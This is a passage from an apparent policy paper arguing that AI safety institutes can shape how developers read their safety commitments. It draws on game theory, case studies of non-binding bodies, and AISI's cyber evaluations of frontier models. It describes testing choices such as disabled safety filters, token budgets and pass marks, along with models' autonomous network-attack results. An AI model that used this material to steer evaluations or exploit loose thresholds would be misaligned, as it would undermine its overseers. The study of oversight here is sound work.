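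An announcement can create a focal point. In one experiment that McAdams describes, players had to match each other's choice among three equally good options. They coordinated 40% of the time on their own and 98% of the time after the experimenters suggested an option. Schelling thought fact-finding reports could have this effect too, more through the specific suggestion they contain than through the facts. If so, readers of a test report might settle on the interpretation of a threshold that it suggests, even if its writers hardly meant to recommend one.

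Suggestions also work when the players' interests conflict, though less reliably. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, had people play a version of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but both lose badly if neither does. A message that highlighted one outcome tended to produce it, even when an openly random process had selected the message. A message from a person worked significantly better than the random one only when the experimenters had chosen that person on merit. Competence may therefore both improve an institute's readings and make others more likely to converge on them. But in another experiment that McAdams cites, more than half of the players ignored an arbiter who recommended an unequal split when an equal one was available. Developers would probably resist a reading that plainly favoured one of their rivals.

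Suppose two developers have promised safeguards for models that give "significant uplift", and each must choose between a strict and a lenient reading. The numbers in the table stand for everything the developers care about, including money, time and safety. In the original game, both are better off if both are strict. If only one is strict, it loses business to its rival, which gains some business but stands out as careless.

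| Choices | Original game | Being lenient alone pays 4 | Leniency also costs c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both lenient | 2 each | 2 each | 2 − c each |
| One strict, one lenient | Strict 0, lenient 1 | Strict 0, lenient 4 | Strict 0, lenient 4 − c |

In the original game, a developer whose rival is strict gets 3 by being strict and 1 by being lenient. If the rival is lenient, it gets 0 by being strict and 2 by being lenient. Each developer therefore does best by matching the other, and both matching outcomes are stable. Suppose a developer thinks its rival will be strict with probability p. Its expected payoff is 3p if it is strict and p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − p, if it is lenient, so it should be strict if p is more than one half. Two lenient developers would both gain by becoming strict together, but neither would gain by switching alone. If an institute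 publicly announces the strict reading, and each developer comes to think the other more likely than not to follow it, both will be strict without any threat.

With more developers, the same announcement has to inspire more confidence. Twelve companies, including Anthropic, have adopted safety frameworks. If strictness were worthwhile only when all twelve were strict, and the payoffs were otherwise the same, each company would choose to be strict only if it saw at least an even chance that the other eleven would too. If they choose independently, each of those eleven would have to be about 94% likely to be strict, since 0.94 to the power of 11 is roughly one half.

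Now suppose that a developer gets 4 if it is lenient while its rival is strict, perhaps because it releases its model months earlier and takes the rival's customers. Leniency is now the better choice whatever the rival does, because a lenient developer gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival is strict and 2 instead of 0 if the rival is lenient. Both developers will be lenient and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were strict. An announcement cannot help, because even a developer that is certain its rival will be strict does better by being lenient. McAdams accepts that sanctions may be necessary in situations like this.

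The announcement can work again if being lenient after it lowers a developer's payoff by some amount, c. A developer with a strict rival then gets 4 − c by being lenient, so it prefers to be strict if c is above 1. With a lenient rival it gets 2 − c by being lenient, so it prefers to be strict only if c is above 2. Strictness is therefore always best when c is above 2. When c is between 1 and 2, a developer again does best to match its rival, and it should be strict if p, the probability that its rival will be strict, is greater than 2 − c. If c is 1.2, it has to be more than 80% sure that its rival will be strict, but if c is 1.8, a little over 20% is enough. A modest loss from leniency can therefore make an announcement effective when neither would have worked alone.

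Eric Posner complained in *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law* that earlier game-theoretic models of social norms "seemed to be able to explain too much". The complaint applies here, since the outcome depends entirely on the payoffs. But the game at least shows which payoff to look for, which is how much a developer gains by being lenient while its rivals are strict. That gain probably varies from one promise to another. Developers lose little by using the same baseline to measure what novices can do, and common figures would be easier to compare, so an institute might settle which baseline they use just by announcing one. An announcement alone is less likely to be enough when the institute's reading would delay a company's best model by six months, because the company would gain more by being lenient.

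An institute's reading is more likely to influence developers when the commitment is new or newly revised. McAdams doubts that an unenforced proclamation to drive on the left would have much effect in a country where everyone already drives on the right. Similarly, if developers have all used a lenient reading for years, each will expect the others to continue, and p will start close to zero.

### Where the cost of leniency could come from

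Parties other than the institute can penalise a developer for ignoring its reading. McAdams points out that the state can influence the penalties people impose on each other. Where a rule forbids smoking, a non-smoker is more likely to complain publicly and a smoker is more likely to give way, even if no official ever enforces the rule. For several centuries, medieval Iceland's courts relied on the winner's relatives to carry out judgments, and a favourable judgment made it easier to rally those relatives. McAdams later argued, in *The Expressive Power of Adjudication*, that tribunals without sanctions can secure compliance by clearing up ambiguities that cause conflict.

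Customers could impose part of the cost. A bank or a government department might buy models only from developers that meet their commitments as AISI or CAISI reads them. The developer weighs the expected loss, so a one-in-ten chance of losing a contract worth 15 would make c equal to 1.5 in the game. Insurers could have a similar effect by charging a lenient developer more or by refusing to cover losses from a model that lacked the safeguards required under the institute's reading.

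Legal liability is less predictable. Someone injured through the misuse of a model might cite the institute's reading to show what a careful developer would have done. The court could disagree, but the developer would have to explain why it thought doing less was enough. Investors might also complain if a company told them it had kept its commitments and they later learned that it had relied on a reading hardly anyone else accepted. Anthropic already reports on one of its thresholds in its securities filings, so the possibility isn't far-fetched.

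A developer's reputation can suffer without a contract or court, but the damage is hard to quantify. Some employees and customers would care a great deal about a finding that the developer had interpreted its promise too leniently, while others would never hear of it. For the damage to fall on the right company, outsiders have to know the institute's reading and which reading each developer is using. Some buyers may want the most capable model and be glad that its developer was lenient.

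### The argument and the objections to it

The argument that a reading can carry weight without a sanction assumes that a commitment has more than one defensible reading. The best objection is that many clauses, such as Google DeepMind's promise to involve outsiders "where required or appropriate", leave the decision to the developer. The argument therefore applies only to promises with a criterion to interpret, such as "significantly help", and to the limits on a developer's discretion.

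The argument also assumes that the institute's reading will be good enough for others to prefer it to the developer's. A developer can object that it knows its model better and that the institute will misinterpret the test results. This objection is strong for automated research, where most of the evidence is inside the company, and weaker for chemical and biological weapons. In every area, it is less convincing because the developer has a stake in the answer. That stake is a reason to prefer an outsider's reading, but not specifically a government institute's. METR, which recently reviewed Anthropic's risk report, could offer readings too.

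That makes the next premise, that outsiders will converge on the institute's reading, harder to defend. McAdams imagines three rival systems of measurement, each with many supporters. One more endorsement makes no difference unless its source stands out, and he thinks official statements often do, because they get more publicity and people see the state as different from private speakers. But there are two institutes, and the authorities that enforce laws drawing on safety frameworks may form their own views. The institutes would be much harder to ignore if they agreed. If AISI measured uplift as a ratio and CAISI measured it in percentage points, a developer could choose whichever suited it and still claim official support.

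The argument then needs outsiders to make developers lose more from leniency than they gain. Critics may say that this brings sanctions back under another name. They would be right about liability, because a court that awards damages is imposing a legal consequence, but the institute still doesn't need the power to impose one. A more serious problem is how large the loss must be. If the payoff in the game for being lenient alone were 10 instead of 4, the loss c would have to be above 7 before a developer with a strict rival preferred to be strict. The company that releases a much stronger model first may well gain on that scale, and a few cautious customers and insurers probably couldn't outweigh that gain.

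Finally, the developer must not be able to avoid the loss by rewriting its promise. Rewriting is easy on paper, since the Seoul commitments allow it and Anthropic has issued five versions of its policy this year. A company that disliked an institute's reading of "significantly help" could replace the phrase with a narrower one. If amending the text means a loss of a, and leniency under the old text means a loss of c, the company will choose the smaller loss. Suppose c is 3 but a is only 0.5. The company will amend, and since 0.5 is below the 1 that the game requires, the institute's announcement will fail.

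But amending a promise has drawbacks for a developer, and an institute's reading can add to them. Before the institute publishes its reading, the developer can apply a lenient one while the public assumes that it has promised something stricter. Afterwards, the developer has to comply with the institute's reading, defend its own or weaken the promise in public. Weakening the promise does not excuse what the developer did under the old version. Some developers will accept the embarrassment. Anthropic, for example, openly gave up its promise to limit its own risks whatever its competitors did. An amendment will be harder to explain if the developer left the wording alone when the institute published its reading and changed it only after one of its models crossed the threshold.

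## Public bodies whose non-binding readings are followed, and when they are not

How developers would respond to an institute's reading is hard to predict, because safety commitments are only a few years old. Other public bodies have published non-binding views for decades, and governments, courts and companies have had time to follow or ignore them. The UN Human Rights Committee interprets a treaty, the OECD's National Contact Points interpret guidelines for companies, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommends safety measures after accidents. Each has changed some decisions and failed to change others it thought important.

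### The UN Human Rights Committee

The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of eighteen independent experts, interprets the treaty that created it, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Covenant protects liberty, fair trials and free speech, among other things. As of the Committee's 2009–10 annual report, 165 states had joined the Covenant, and 113 of them had also accepted a protocol that lets individuals complain to the Committee about a state (UN Human Rights Committee, 2010). *Giving Meaning and Effect to Human Rights*, an essay on the Committee members' work, treats authoritative interpretation as their most important contribution.

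When the Committee takes up a complaint, the state has six months to answer in writing. The Committee cannot send investigators, so it relies mainly on what the two sides submit. It then publishes its conclusion and reasons as its "Views". It also publishes general comments, which explain how it understands an article of the treaty without deciding anyone's case.

The best-known endorsement of these readings came from the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles legal disputes between states, in *Case Concerning Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010). Diallo, a Guinean businessman, had lived in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo for about thirty years when its government expelled him in 1996. Guinea sued on his behalf. Under the Covenant, a state may expel a foreigner who is there lawfully only by a decision "in accordance with law", and one question was whether the state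 had only to obey its own law. The court held that the domestic law must also be compatible with the Covenant and that the expulsion must not be arbitrary.

The judges observed that the Committee had read the article in the same way. They said they were "in no way obliged" to follow it, but should give "great weight" to the reading of an independent body that states had set up specifically to supervise the treaty. They added that both individuals and states were entitled to clarity and consistency in the law. These reasons concern the Committee's appointment and the advantage of having a single reading, not whether the Committee knew more than the judges, so they are closer to McAdams's focal points than to expert authority.

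In *Diallo*, though, the judges could easily follow the Committee's reading because they had already reached the same answer themselves. Ten years later, the court faced a treaty committee whose reading it thought was wrong.

In June 2017 the United Arab Emirates barred Qatari nationals from entering the country (Ulfstein, 2022, *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates*). Qatar sued under the convention against racial discrimination, which covers distinctions based on "national or ethnic origin". The central question was whether a person's "national origin" includes their current nationality. Since 2004, the committee that supervises the convention had considered that treating people differently because of their citizenship could amount to discrimination if the treatment was out of proportion to a legitimate aim. Qatar also complained directly to the committee, which decided that it had jurisdiction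 (Stanculescu, *Nationality vs. National Origin*).

The International Court of Justice decided the opposite in *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates* (2021), reasoning that national origin is a bond a person has from birth, whereas nationality is a legal status that can change. The Court also relied on a clause that excludes distinctions between citizens and non-citizens, and on the drafting records. The American Society of International Law reports that the judges voted eleven to six that the Court had no jurisdiction.

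The majority in *Qatar* recalled the Court's statement about "great weight" in *Diallo* and said that it had carefully considered the committee's position. But it did not explain how much weight it had given that position or what would have changed the result. After *Qatar*, "great weight" seems to mean that judges must consider a committee's reading, and perhaps that the reading can sway them in a close case. Judges can still interpret the treaty themselves and prefer their own answer.

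National courts are less consistent. *Giving Due Consideration*, a study of how they use the findings of UN human rights bodies, found that practice varies widely between countries, courts and individual judges. Some judges cite the findings, and a few decisions refer to something like a duty to consider them. Other judges reject them as irrelevant or may not know that they exist. A citation shows only that a judge considered a finding, and the government may still not change its conduct.

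Governments have objected when the UN Human Rights Committee has claimed more authority. In 1994 it published a general comment on reservations, the exceptions that states attach when they join a treaty. The Committee claimed the authority to decide whether a reservation was compatible with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The United States and Britain objected the next year, and the United States argued that the Covenant gave the Committee no power to issue binding interpretations. In 2008 the Committee circulated a draft suggesting that its accumulated findings could count as evidence of how the states themselves understood the treaty. Several governments disagreed, and the Committee left the idea out of the final text.

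The governments had a reasonable objection, but only to binding authority. A state can agree that a committee may examine complaints without agreeing that it may settle every doubt about the treaty, and some states might never have joined on those terms. A state that is not bound by the Committee's readings can still owe an explanation when it prefers another one.

### The OECD's National Contact Points

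The National Contact Points work with a text closer to a voluntary safety commitment, the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. The Guidelines are recommendations from governments to companies on subjects such as human rights, employment, bribery and the environment. Governments adopted them in 1976 and added a complaints procedure in 2000. According to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), 52 countries now have a contact point, usually a small government office. The companies did not write the Guidelines or have to sign them.

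Anyone can complain to a contact point about a company that operates in or from its country. If the contact point decides that the complaint deserves further examination, it tries to bring the two sides to an agreement, usually through mediation, and then publishes a final statement. The statement may recommend changes, and it may include a "determination", a finding on whether the company observed the Guidelines. To make a determination, the contact point has to decide what the Guidelines required and apply that reading to the company.

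In April 2021 a group of drivers' unions complained about Uber to the Dutch contact point for the OECD Guidelines, and the two sides could not agree on terms for mediation. In May 2025 the contact point published a statement finding that Uber had failed to observe the Guidelines in three respects, including how it consulted its drivers. The contact point applied a standard of meaningful two-way communication and found that drivers and their representatives had not had enough of a part in decisions about their pay and working conditions. Uber now has a specific account of what it would have to change, although the contact point took four years to produce it.

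Most complaints to the contact points end without a determination of whether the company met the Guidelines. In 2025 the contact points received 120 new cases, more than twice the previous record, and individuals submitted 71% of them. They closed 56 cases that year, 26 of which they had rejected after the initial assessment. Of the 30 they had accepted, seven ended in agreements and seven in determinations, all of them against the company. Only seven of the 52 contact points have made a determination in a case closed in the last three years. The others may recommend improvements, but they don't decide whether the company's past conduct met the Guidelines.

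Little is known about what companies do afterwards. Sixteen of the cases that contact points concluded in 2024 included plans for follow-up, but in 2025 contact points reported following up on their recommendations in only six cases. Two companies had carried out the recommendations in full, and two had carried out none of them. In the other two cases, the contact point recorded the parties' opinions without reaching a conclusion. Companies can also dispute a finding openly, as the clothing retailer Shein did in September 2025 after the French contact point found that it had not observed several provisions.

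A British case shows what a statement can contribute. In 2019, three campaign groups complained that Bonsucro, which certifies sugar as sustainable, had readmitted the Thai sugar company Mitr Phol despite allegations of human rights violations in Cambodia. After mediation failed, the UK contact point determined in January 2022 that Bonsucro had breached the Guidelines by failing to check Mitr Phol's human rights record properly or use its influence over the company. It rejected the complaint about Bonsucro's own grievance procedure. When the office contacted the parties again in September 2024, they had still not settled. They resumed talks in January 2025 and later reported an agreement on the underlying issues.

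The statement probably helped, since mediation had failed before the office made its finding and the parties resumed talks a few months after the office followed up. But those talks came three years after the finding and took place outside the contact point's procedure. The parties may have had other reasons to settle, such as legal costs or new managers.

Campaigners think this is too little. SOMO's *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system* describes a review by the campaign network OECD Watch of 250 complaints over fifteen years, which found that companies had almost never had to answer for wrongdoing. OECD Watch's latest assessment, *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026), acknowledges that many complaints have contributed to remedies or changed business practices. It also finds that contact points perform unequally and argues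 that companies will not act responsibly without binding regulation.

OECD Watch has an interest in stronger rules, but the OECD figures support much of its criticism. The figures also suggest that some contact points may gain influence through other institutions. In 2025, nine reported that government policies or regulations refer to them directly or give them a role in carrying out the rules. The OECD adopted guidance on responsible AI in 2026, so contact points may receive more complaints about AI companies.

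### The US National Transportation Safety Board

The NTSB investigates accidents, determines their probable causes and recommends changes to whoever is best placed to make them, such as a regulator, airline, manufacturer or trade union. Unlike the other two bodies, it does not usually interpret a promise or a treaty. Its recommendations are readings only in a loose sense, as conclusions about what safety requires after a particular accident. It interprets a text more directly when a recipient replies, because it must then decide whether the recipient's action meets the wording of the recommendation.

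Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 within the Department of Transportation and made it independent in 1974. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the NTSB notes that it may not regulate transport or begin enforcement action, and attributes its influence to a reputation for objectivity and thoroughness. But it can enter accident sites, inspect records and issue subpoenas, so it does not depend on companies' goodwill for evidence. It also controls what information the companies and agencies in an investigation may release.

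The NTSB can publish extensive evidence. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, it put more than 19,000 pages in its public docket, according to AVweb's *NTSB*. It then issued 50 recommendations. Anyone who disagrees with a recommendation can examine most of the material behind it.

Federal law gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to answer each recommendation that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) addresses to the department. The Secretary must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and must give reasons for a refusal. Companies and states have no such duty. In the 2025 fiscal year, NTSB staff followed up by email or phone 138 times with recipients who had not replied. When a reply arrives, the staff evaluate it and propose a classification, which the Board's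 members approve. The NTSB tracks each recommendation until it closes it, usually after several years.

The NTSB has long reported that recipients accept most of its recommendations. Its *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* lists rates between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. Its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 113 recommendations closed as acceptable in 2025 and 12 as unacceptable, which gives a rate of 90%. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* web page has lower totals for the same year, 67 and 9, which give a similar rate of 88%.

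These rates cover only recommendations that the NTSB has closed, and a recommendation can stay open for years if its recipient refuses to act. The annual report's 2025 figures show how much this matters.

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable | Closed as unacceptable | Acceptance rate | Still open after an unacceptable reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 9 | 6 | 60% | 60 |
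| Rest of the Department of Transportation | 18 | 0 | 100% | 126 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 90% | 11 |
| All other recipients | 77 | 5 | 94% | Not reported |

The rest of the Department of Transportation has a perfect rate for the year, but 126 recommendations to it were still open after replies that the NTSB considered unacceptable. These had built up over many years, so adding them to the 2025 refusals would be wrong. Still, a closed-case rate of 90% doesn't mean that recipients do 90% of what the NTSB asks.

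Journalists who counted differently found less compliance. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that the NTSB had closed nearly a quarter of its recommendations to the FAA since 2000 because the response was unacceptable, or had replaced them after a later crash. According to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), the federal railroad regulator had acted on five of 81 recommendations.

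Some recipients comply with recommendations even when they have no legal duty to reply. In September 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington state, killing all ten people on board. Investigators found that a missing lock ring had allowed part of the tail's control system to separate. The NTSB has no power over De Havilland Canada, the company responsible for the design, but the company revised its maintenance manual to require mechanics to replace the ring whenever they disassemble that part. It also clarified the assembly instructions and warned operators about an unapproved seal. The NTSB closed all three recommendations to the company in April 2026. The changes were cheap, and the investigation had shown exactly what went wrong.

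The FAA has resisted a much more expensive recommendation for about two decades. Aircraft in busy airspace must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. The NTSB also wants them to carry ADS-B In, which shows pilots the positions of other aircraft. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* reports that the Board has urged this several times, including after a mid-air collision in Alaska in 2019. The FAA had not required it when the airliner and the helicopter collided in 2025. According to AVweb, the NTSB's simulations indicated that ADS-B In with alerts could have warned the crews up to 59 seconds before impact.

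After the same accident, the NTSB also issued urgent recommendations in March 2025 about the design of the airspace around the airport, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The Board and the Secretary's duty to reply were the same as before, but a local change to the airspace was easier to make than one requiring equipment in thousands of aircraft. Public attention after 67 deaths must have helped too.

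Congress then took up the recommendation that the FAA had not adopted. DLA Piper (2026) reported that the House voted 264 to 133 in February for the ROTOR Act, a Senate bill to require ADS-B In, one vote short of the two-thirds majority needed under a fast-track procedure. House committee leaders preferred their own bill, the ALERT Act. Two days after the vote, the NTSB (2026) objected in a public letter that the ALERT Act would not implement many of its recommendations, including the one on ADS-B In. The objection seems to have had some effect. By late March the bill's sponsors had met the Board and accepted its technical help (NTSB, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section* cites NTSB recommendations by number.

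Progress then slowed again. In July, Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that many serious safety gaps remained and that Congress had left for its summer recess without acting on a final bill. In November, Funk (2026) reported a deal covering civilian aircraft in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*. The head of the main pilots' union said Congress had to require the equipment because the FAA had not. On 7 December, lawmakers announced a compromise that also covers military aircraft, except on special high-security missions. ABC News (2026), in *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*, expected a vote that week as part of a larger package.

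If the bill passes, a recommendation that the FAA resisted for two decades will become law. The NTSB's evidence and persistence helped Congress know what to require, but Congress acted only after the kind of disaster the recommendation was meant to prevent. Even without a mandate, some airlines had bought the equipment for newer planes, and private pilots often use a portable receiver with a tablet computer.

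### Which features go with being followed

The three bodies differ most in how they get their facts and in what a recipient has to do after receiving their views.

| Feature | Human Rights Committee | National Contact Points | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The treaty tells it to monitor states, but some states deny that it can settle the treaty's meaning | Governments tell them to handle complaints, but few make determinations | A statute tells it to find causes and recommend changes |
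| Access to facts | Mainly written submissions | Mainly what the parties provide | Subpoenas, site inspections and records |
| Published reasons | Yes | Yes, but often without a finding on past conduct | Yes, with much of the evidence |
| Duty to reply | States must answer a complaint | None for companies | The Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days |
| Another body able to act | Courts | Regulators in some countries | Transport regulators and Congress |

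Whenever a reading was followed, the body that issued it had a mandate and had published its reasons. The judges in *Diallo* relied on the Human Rights Committee's mandate, Bonsucro had a reasoned statement to respond to, and De Havilland Canada could see how the missing ring had caused the crash. In the strongest cases, another body also had the power to act. The Court could issue orders to Congo, which the Committee could not do, and the NTSB needed the FAA or Congress to make airlines buy new equipment.

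These features may help a body to be heard, but they were also present in cases where the other side did not agree. The racial discrimination committee had a clear mandate, had published its position and was dealing with a court that could act on it, but the judges preferred a different reading. The NTSB had all five features when it recommended ADS-B In, and the FAA still did not require it.

Cost explains some of the remaining difference. A new instruction about a lock ring is cheap, but equipping whole fleets is expensive. InvestigateTV found that costs and competing priorities had delayed aviation safety improvements for years. This fits the earlier game, in which an announcement works when a developer gains little by being lenient but fails when the developer gains a lot. Cost does not explain *Qatar*, where the judges had no equipment to buy. They had their own method of interpretation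 and the power to decide the case, so they could disagree with the committee without losing anything.

Access to facts seems to matter less when the dispute is about what words mean. Subpoenas help the NTSB explain how a plane crashed, but they would not have helped decide whether "national origin" includes nationality. They would matter more for a commitment whose meaning depends on technical evidence, such as how much help a novice needs to make a weapon.

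The evidence that a duty to reply increases acceptance of recommendations is weak. In 2025 the Department of Transportation, which has such a duty, accepted 27 of the 33 recommendations that the NTSB closed, or 82%. All other recipients, including the Coast Guard, accepted 86 of 92, or 93%. This does not show that the duty makes recipients less cooperative, because the NTSB may send its most difficult recommendations to regulators, since only they can impose a rule on a whole industry. All six of the department's refusals came from the FAA. The duty does make refusals harder to overlook, because the department must give reasons that the NTSB can answer in public and Congress can examine.

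Three bodies are too few to show which of these features causes people to follow a reading. Even if each feature were either present or absent, the five features would allow 32 combinations, and three bodies can cover at most three. "Followed" also means something different in each case. A court cited the Human Rights Committee, companies and complainants reached agreements after going to a contact point, and the NTSB decided for itself whether a recipient had done enough. In *Diallo*, the judges would probably have reached the same result if the Committee had written nothing.

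These three bodies are also unusual. The NTSB is well known because it has been influential, and a sample that included forgotten commissions and advisory boards would probably show that such bodies are followed less often. None of the three interprets promises that companies wrote for themselves and can amend at will. A company cannot rewrite the OECD Guidelines after losing a case, and the UAE could not have changed the racial discrimination convention on its own.

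Comparisons within each system would be more informative. All 52 contact points work from the same Guidelines, but only a few make determinations. If complaints were otherwise similar and companies carried out recommendations more often after a determination than after a statement without one, that would be fairly good evidence that a clear finding matters. Six follow-ups in a year are far too few to tell.

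## How a test report gives meaning to a commitment

AISI and CAISI have a much shorter record than the bodies that interpret treaties or investigate crashes, and much of it consists of test reports. A report can affect what people take a promise to mean even if it never mentions the promise, because testers have to decide what counts as having a dangerous ability in order to test a model for it. AISI made several such decisions when it tested an Anthropic model in April 2026.

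### AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, Anthropic gave it to selected partners for defensive work. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". Each challenge tests a narrow skill. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI averaged the results of five runs and allowed up to 50 million tokens in each. Tokens are the short pieces of text a model reads and writes, and evaluators count them to measure how much computing a model uses on a task.

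The harder test was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a company's network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill at attacking industrial ones.

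AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to their network. This finding resembles a capability threshold, but AISI did not link it to any developer's threshold.

### What each choice settles

To test whether a model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, a tester has to decide what "hardened" means. One way for a model to meet the threshold is to carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from only a high-level goal, and the tester defines "hardened" by choosing the targets. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for actions that would have set off alarms, so AISI could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. If "hardened" means well defended, finishing "The Last Ones" would not meet OpenAI's threshold,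 however often a model did it.

The same word mattered when OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra, which it placed at Critical in September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, OpenAI's experts had Astra try to attack a widely used browser. It had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also breached a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

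Irregular, a private security lab, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. The model solved 86, some by exploiting previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. Yet Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI and Irregular used different targets, so both accounts can be accurate. But someone who took "hardened" to mean what Irregular calls "fully hardened" could not have rated Astra Critical on Irregular's evidence.

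The tester also needs something to compare the model with. AISI compared Mythos Preview with earlier models and with the hours a human expert would need for the same work. These comparisons show that models are improving and that the work takes skill, but not how much more an attacker could do with the model than without it, which is what a commitment about "uplift" concerns.

Biology tests show how much the choice of comparison group can matter. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help, but OpenAI's tests compare the model with experts, on the theory that novices lack practical laboratory knowledge. On one set of virology questions, 36 experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its cutoff at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 55.8%. On a test of practical know-how, the cutoff is 80%, which is the score experts would get as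 a group by pooling their answers and taking the most common one.

Testers also choose whether to leave the model's safeguards on. AISI's *Incident Report*, about a cyber test that went wrong, explains that the institute tests models with access to the open internet and "with some safety filters disabled". This approximates what the model could do for someone who had got past the filters. A test with all the filters on would show what an ordinary customer could get. Testing with filters disabled suits a threshold based on what "the model can" do, while testing with them on bears more on whether a developer has "sufficiently minimized" the risk.

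Whether refusals count as successes can decide the result. On the know-how test, where the threshold is 80%, Astra answered 63.3% of the questions correctly but refused many of the others. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as successes, to avoid underestimating the model, and this comes to 90%.

Finally, someone has to decide what score counts as serious. AISI set no pass mark for "The Last Ones", and three successes in ten can support different conclusions. A company buying a model to do its accounts would think it useless if it failed seven times in ten, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

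A result from ten attempts also depends heavily on luck. The 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten runs from about 7% to 65%. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes AISI's finding, reported in May, that a newer version of the same model finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. Two equally able versions would differ by three or more successes on "The Last Ones" roughly a quarter of the time, so that result alone is weak evidence of improvement. The success on "Cooling Tower" is more impressive because no model had completed it before. A threshold therefore has to specify which version of a model it covers and how often the model must succeed.

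Developers set pass marks, sometimes on little evidence. For a new test of whether a model can predict how mutations affect a protein, OpenAI chose a provisional pass mark of 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI acknowledges that setting the pass mark is difficult, and an institute with access to secret information about weapons might well choose a different one.

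### How the testing budget changes the answer

AISI has studied in unusual detail the choice of how much computing to let a model use. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, its study with Irregular, found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. AISI followed with a broader briefing, *More compute, more capability*, in July 2026. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) highlighted the briefing's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

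Evaluators usually give a model a fixed token budget and report one score. AISI raised the budget in stages and recorded how the score changed on tests in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare. Models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only once the budget reached at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, but on a healthcare test every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by running its code or trying an attack.

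A small token budget mostly cuts off long tasks. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI compared the time a skilled human would need with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve the task. The number of tokens rose with the human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. No model finished "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens.

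AISI summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with an 80% chance of success. For the best models on its narrow cyber tasks, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The same increase raised one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

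Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that can complete a cyber task that would take an expert eight hours. If the standard is an 80% success rate, a leading model falls well short of that threshold with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and comfortably passes it with 50 million. The twentyfold increase in budget produces a sevenfold increase in the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at that success rate. If the horizon grows at a steady proportional rate between those points, it reaches eight hours at about 21 million tokens. Whether the promise applies to this model therefore depends on the token budget, so the threshold has no fixed meaning until someone states one.

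AISI's results don't support a developer's possible objection that a large enough budget would make any model look dangerous. The healthcare scores levelled off, and older models gained less from extra computing than newer ones. The results also suggest that a budget can be defensibly chosen by raising it until the model stops reaching harder tasks. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on this basis. The method has a practical limit. Mythos Preview was still improving on the ranges at 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed, so its result there is only a lower bound.

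Another option is the largest budget a plausible attacker could afford. A threshold defined this way would become stricter as tokens became cheaper, without any change to its wording. Either approach would be better than leaving the budget unstated, but they could give quite different answers, so a developer would need to know which one applied before running the test.

### How ministers used the Mythos result

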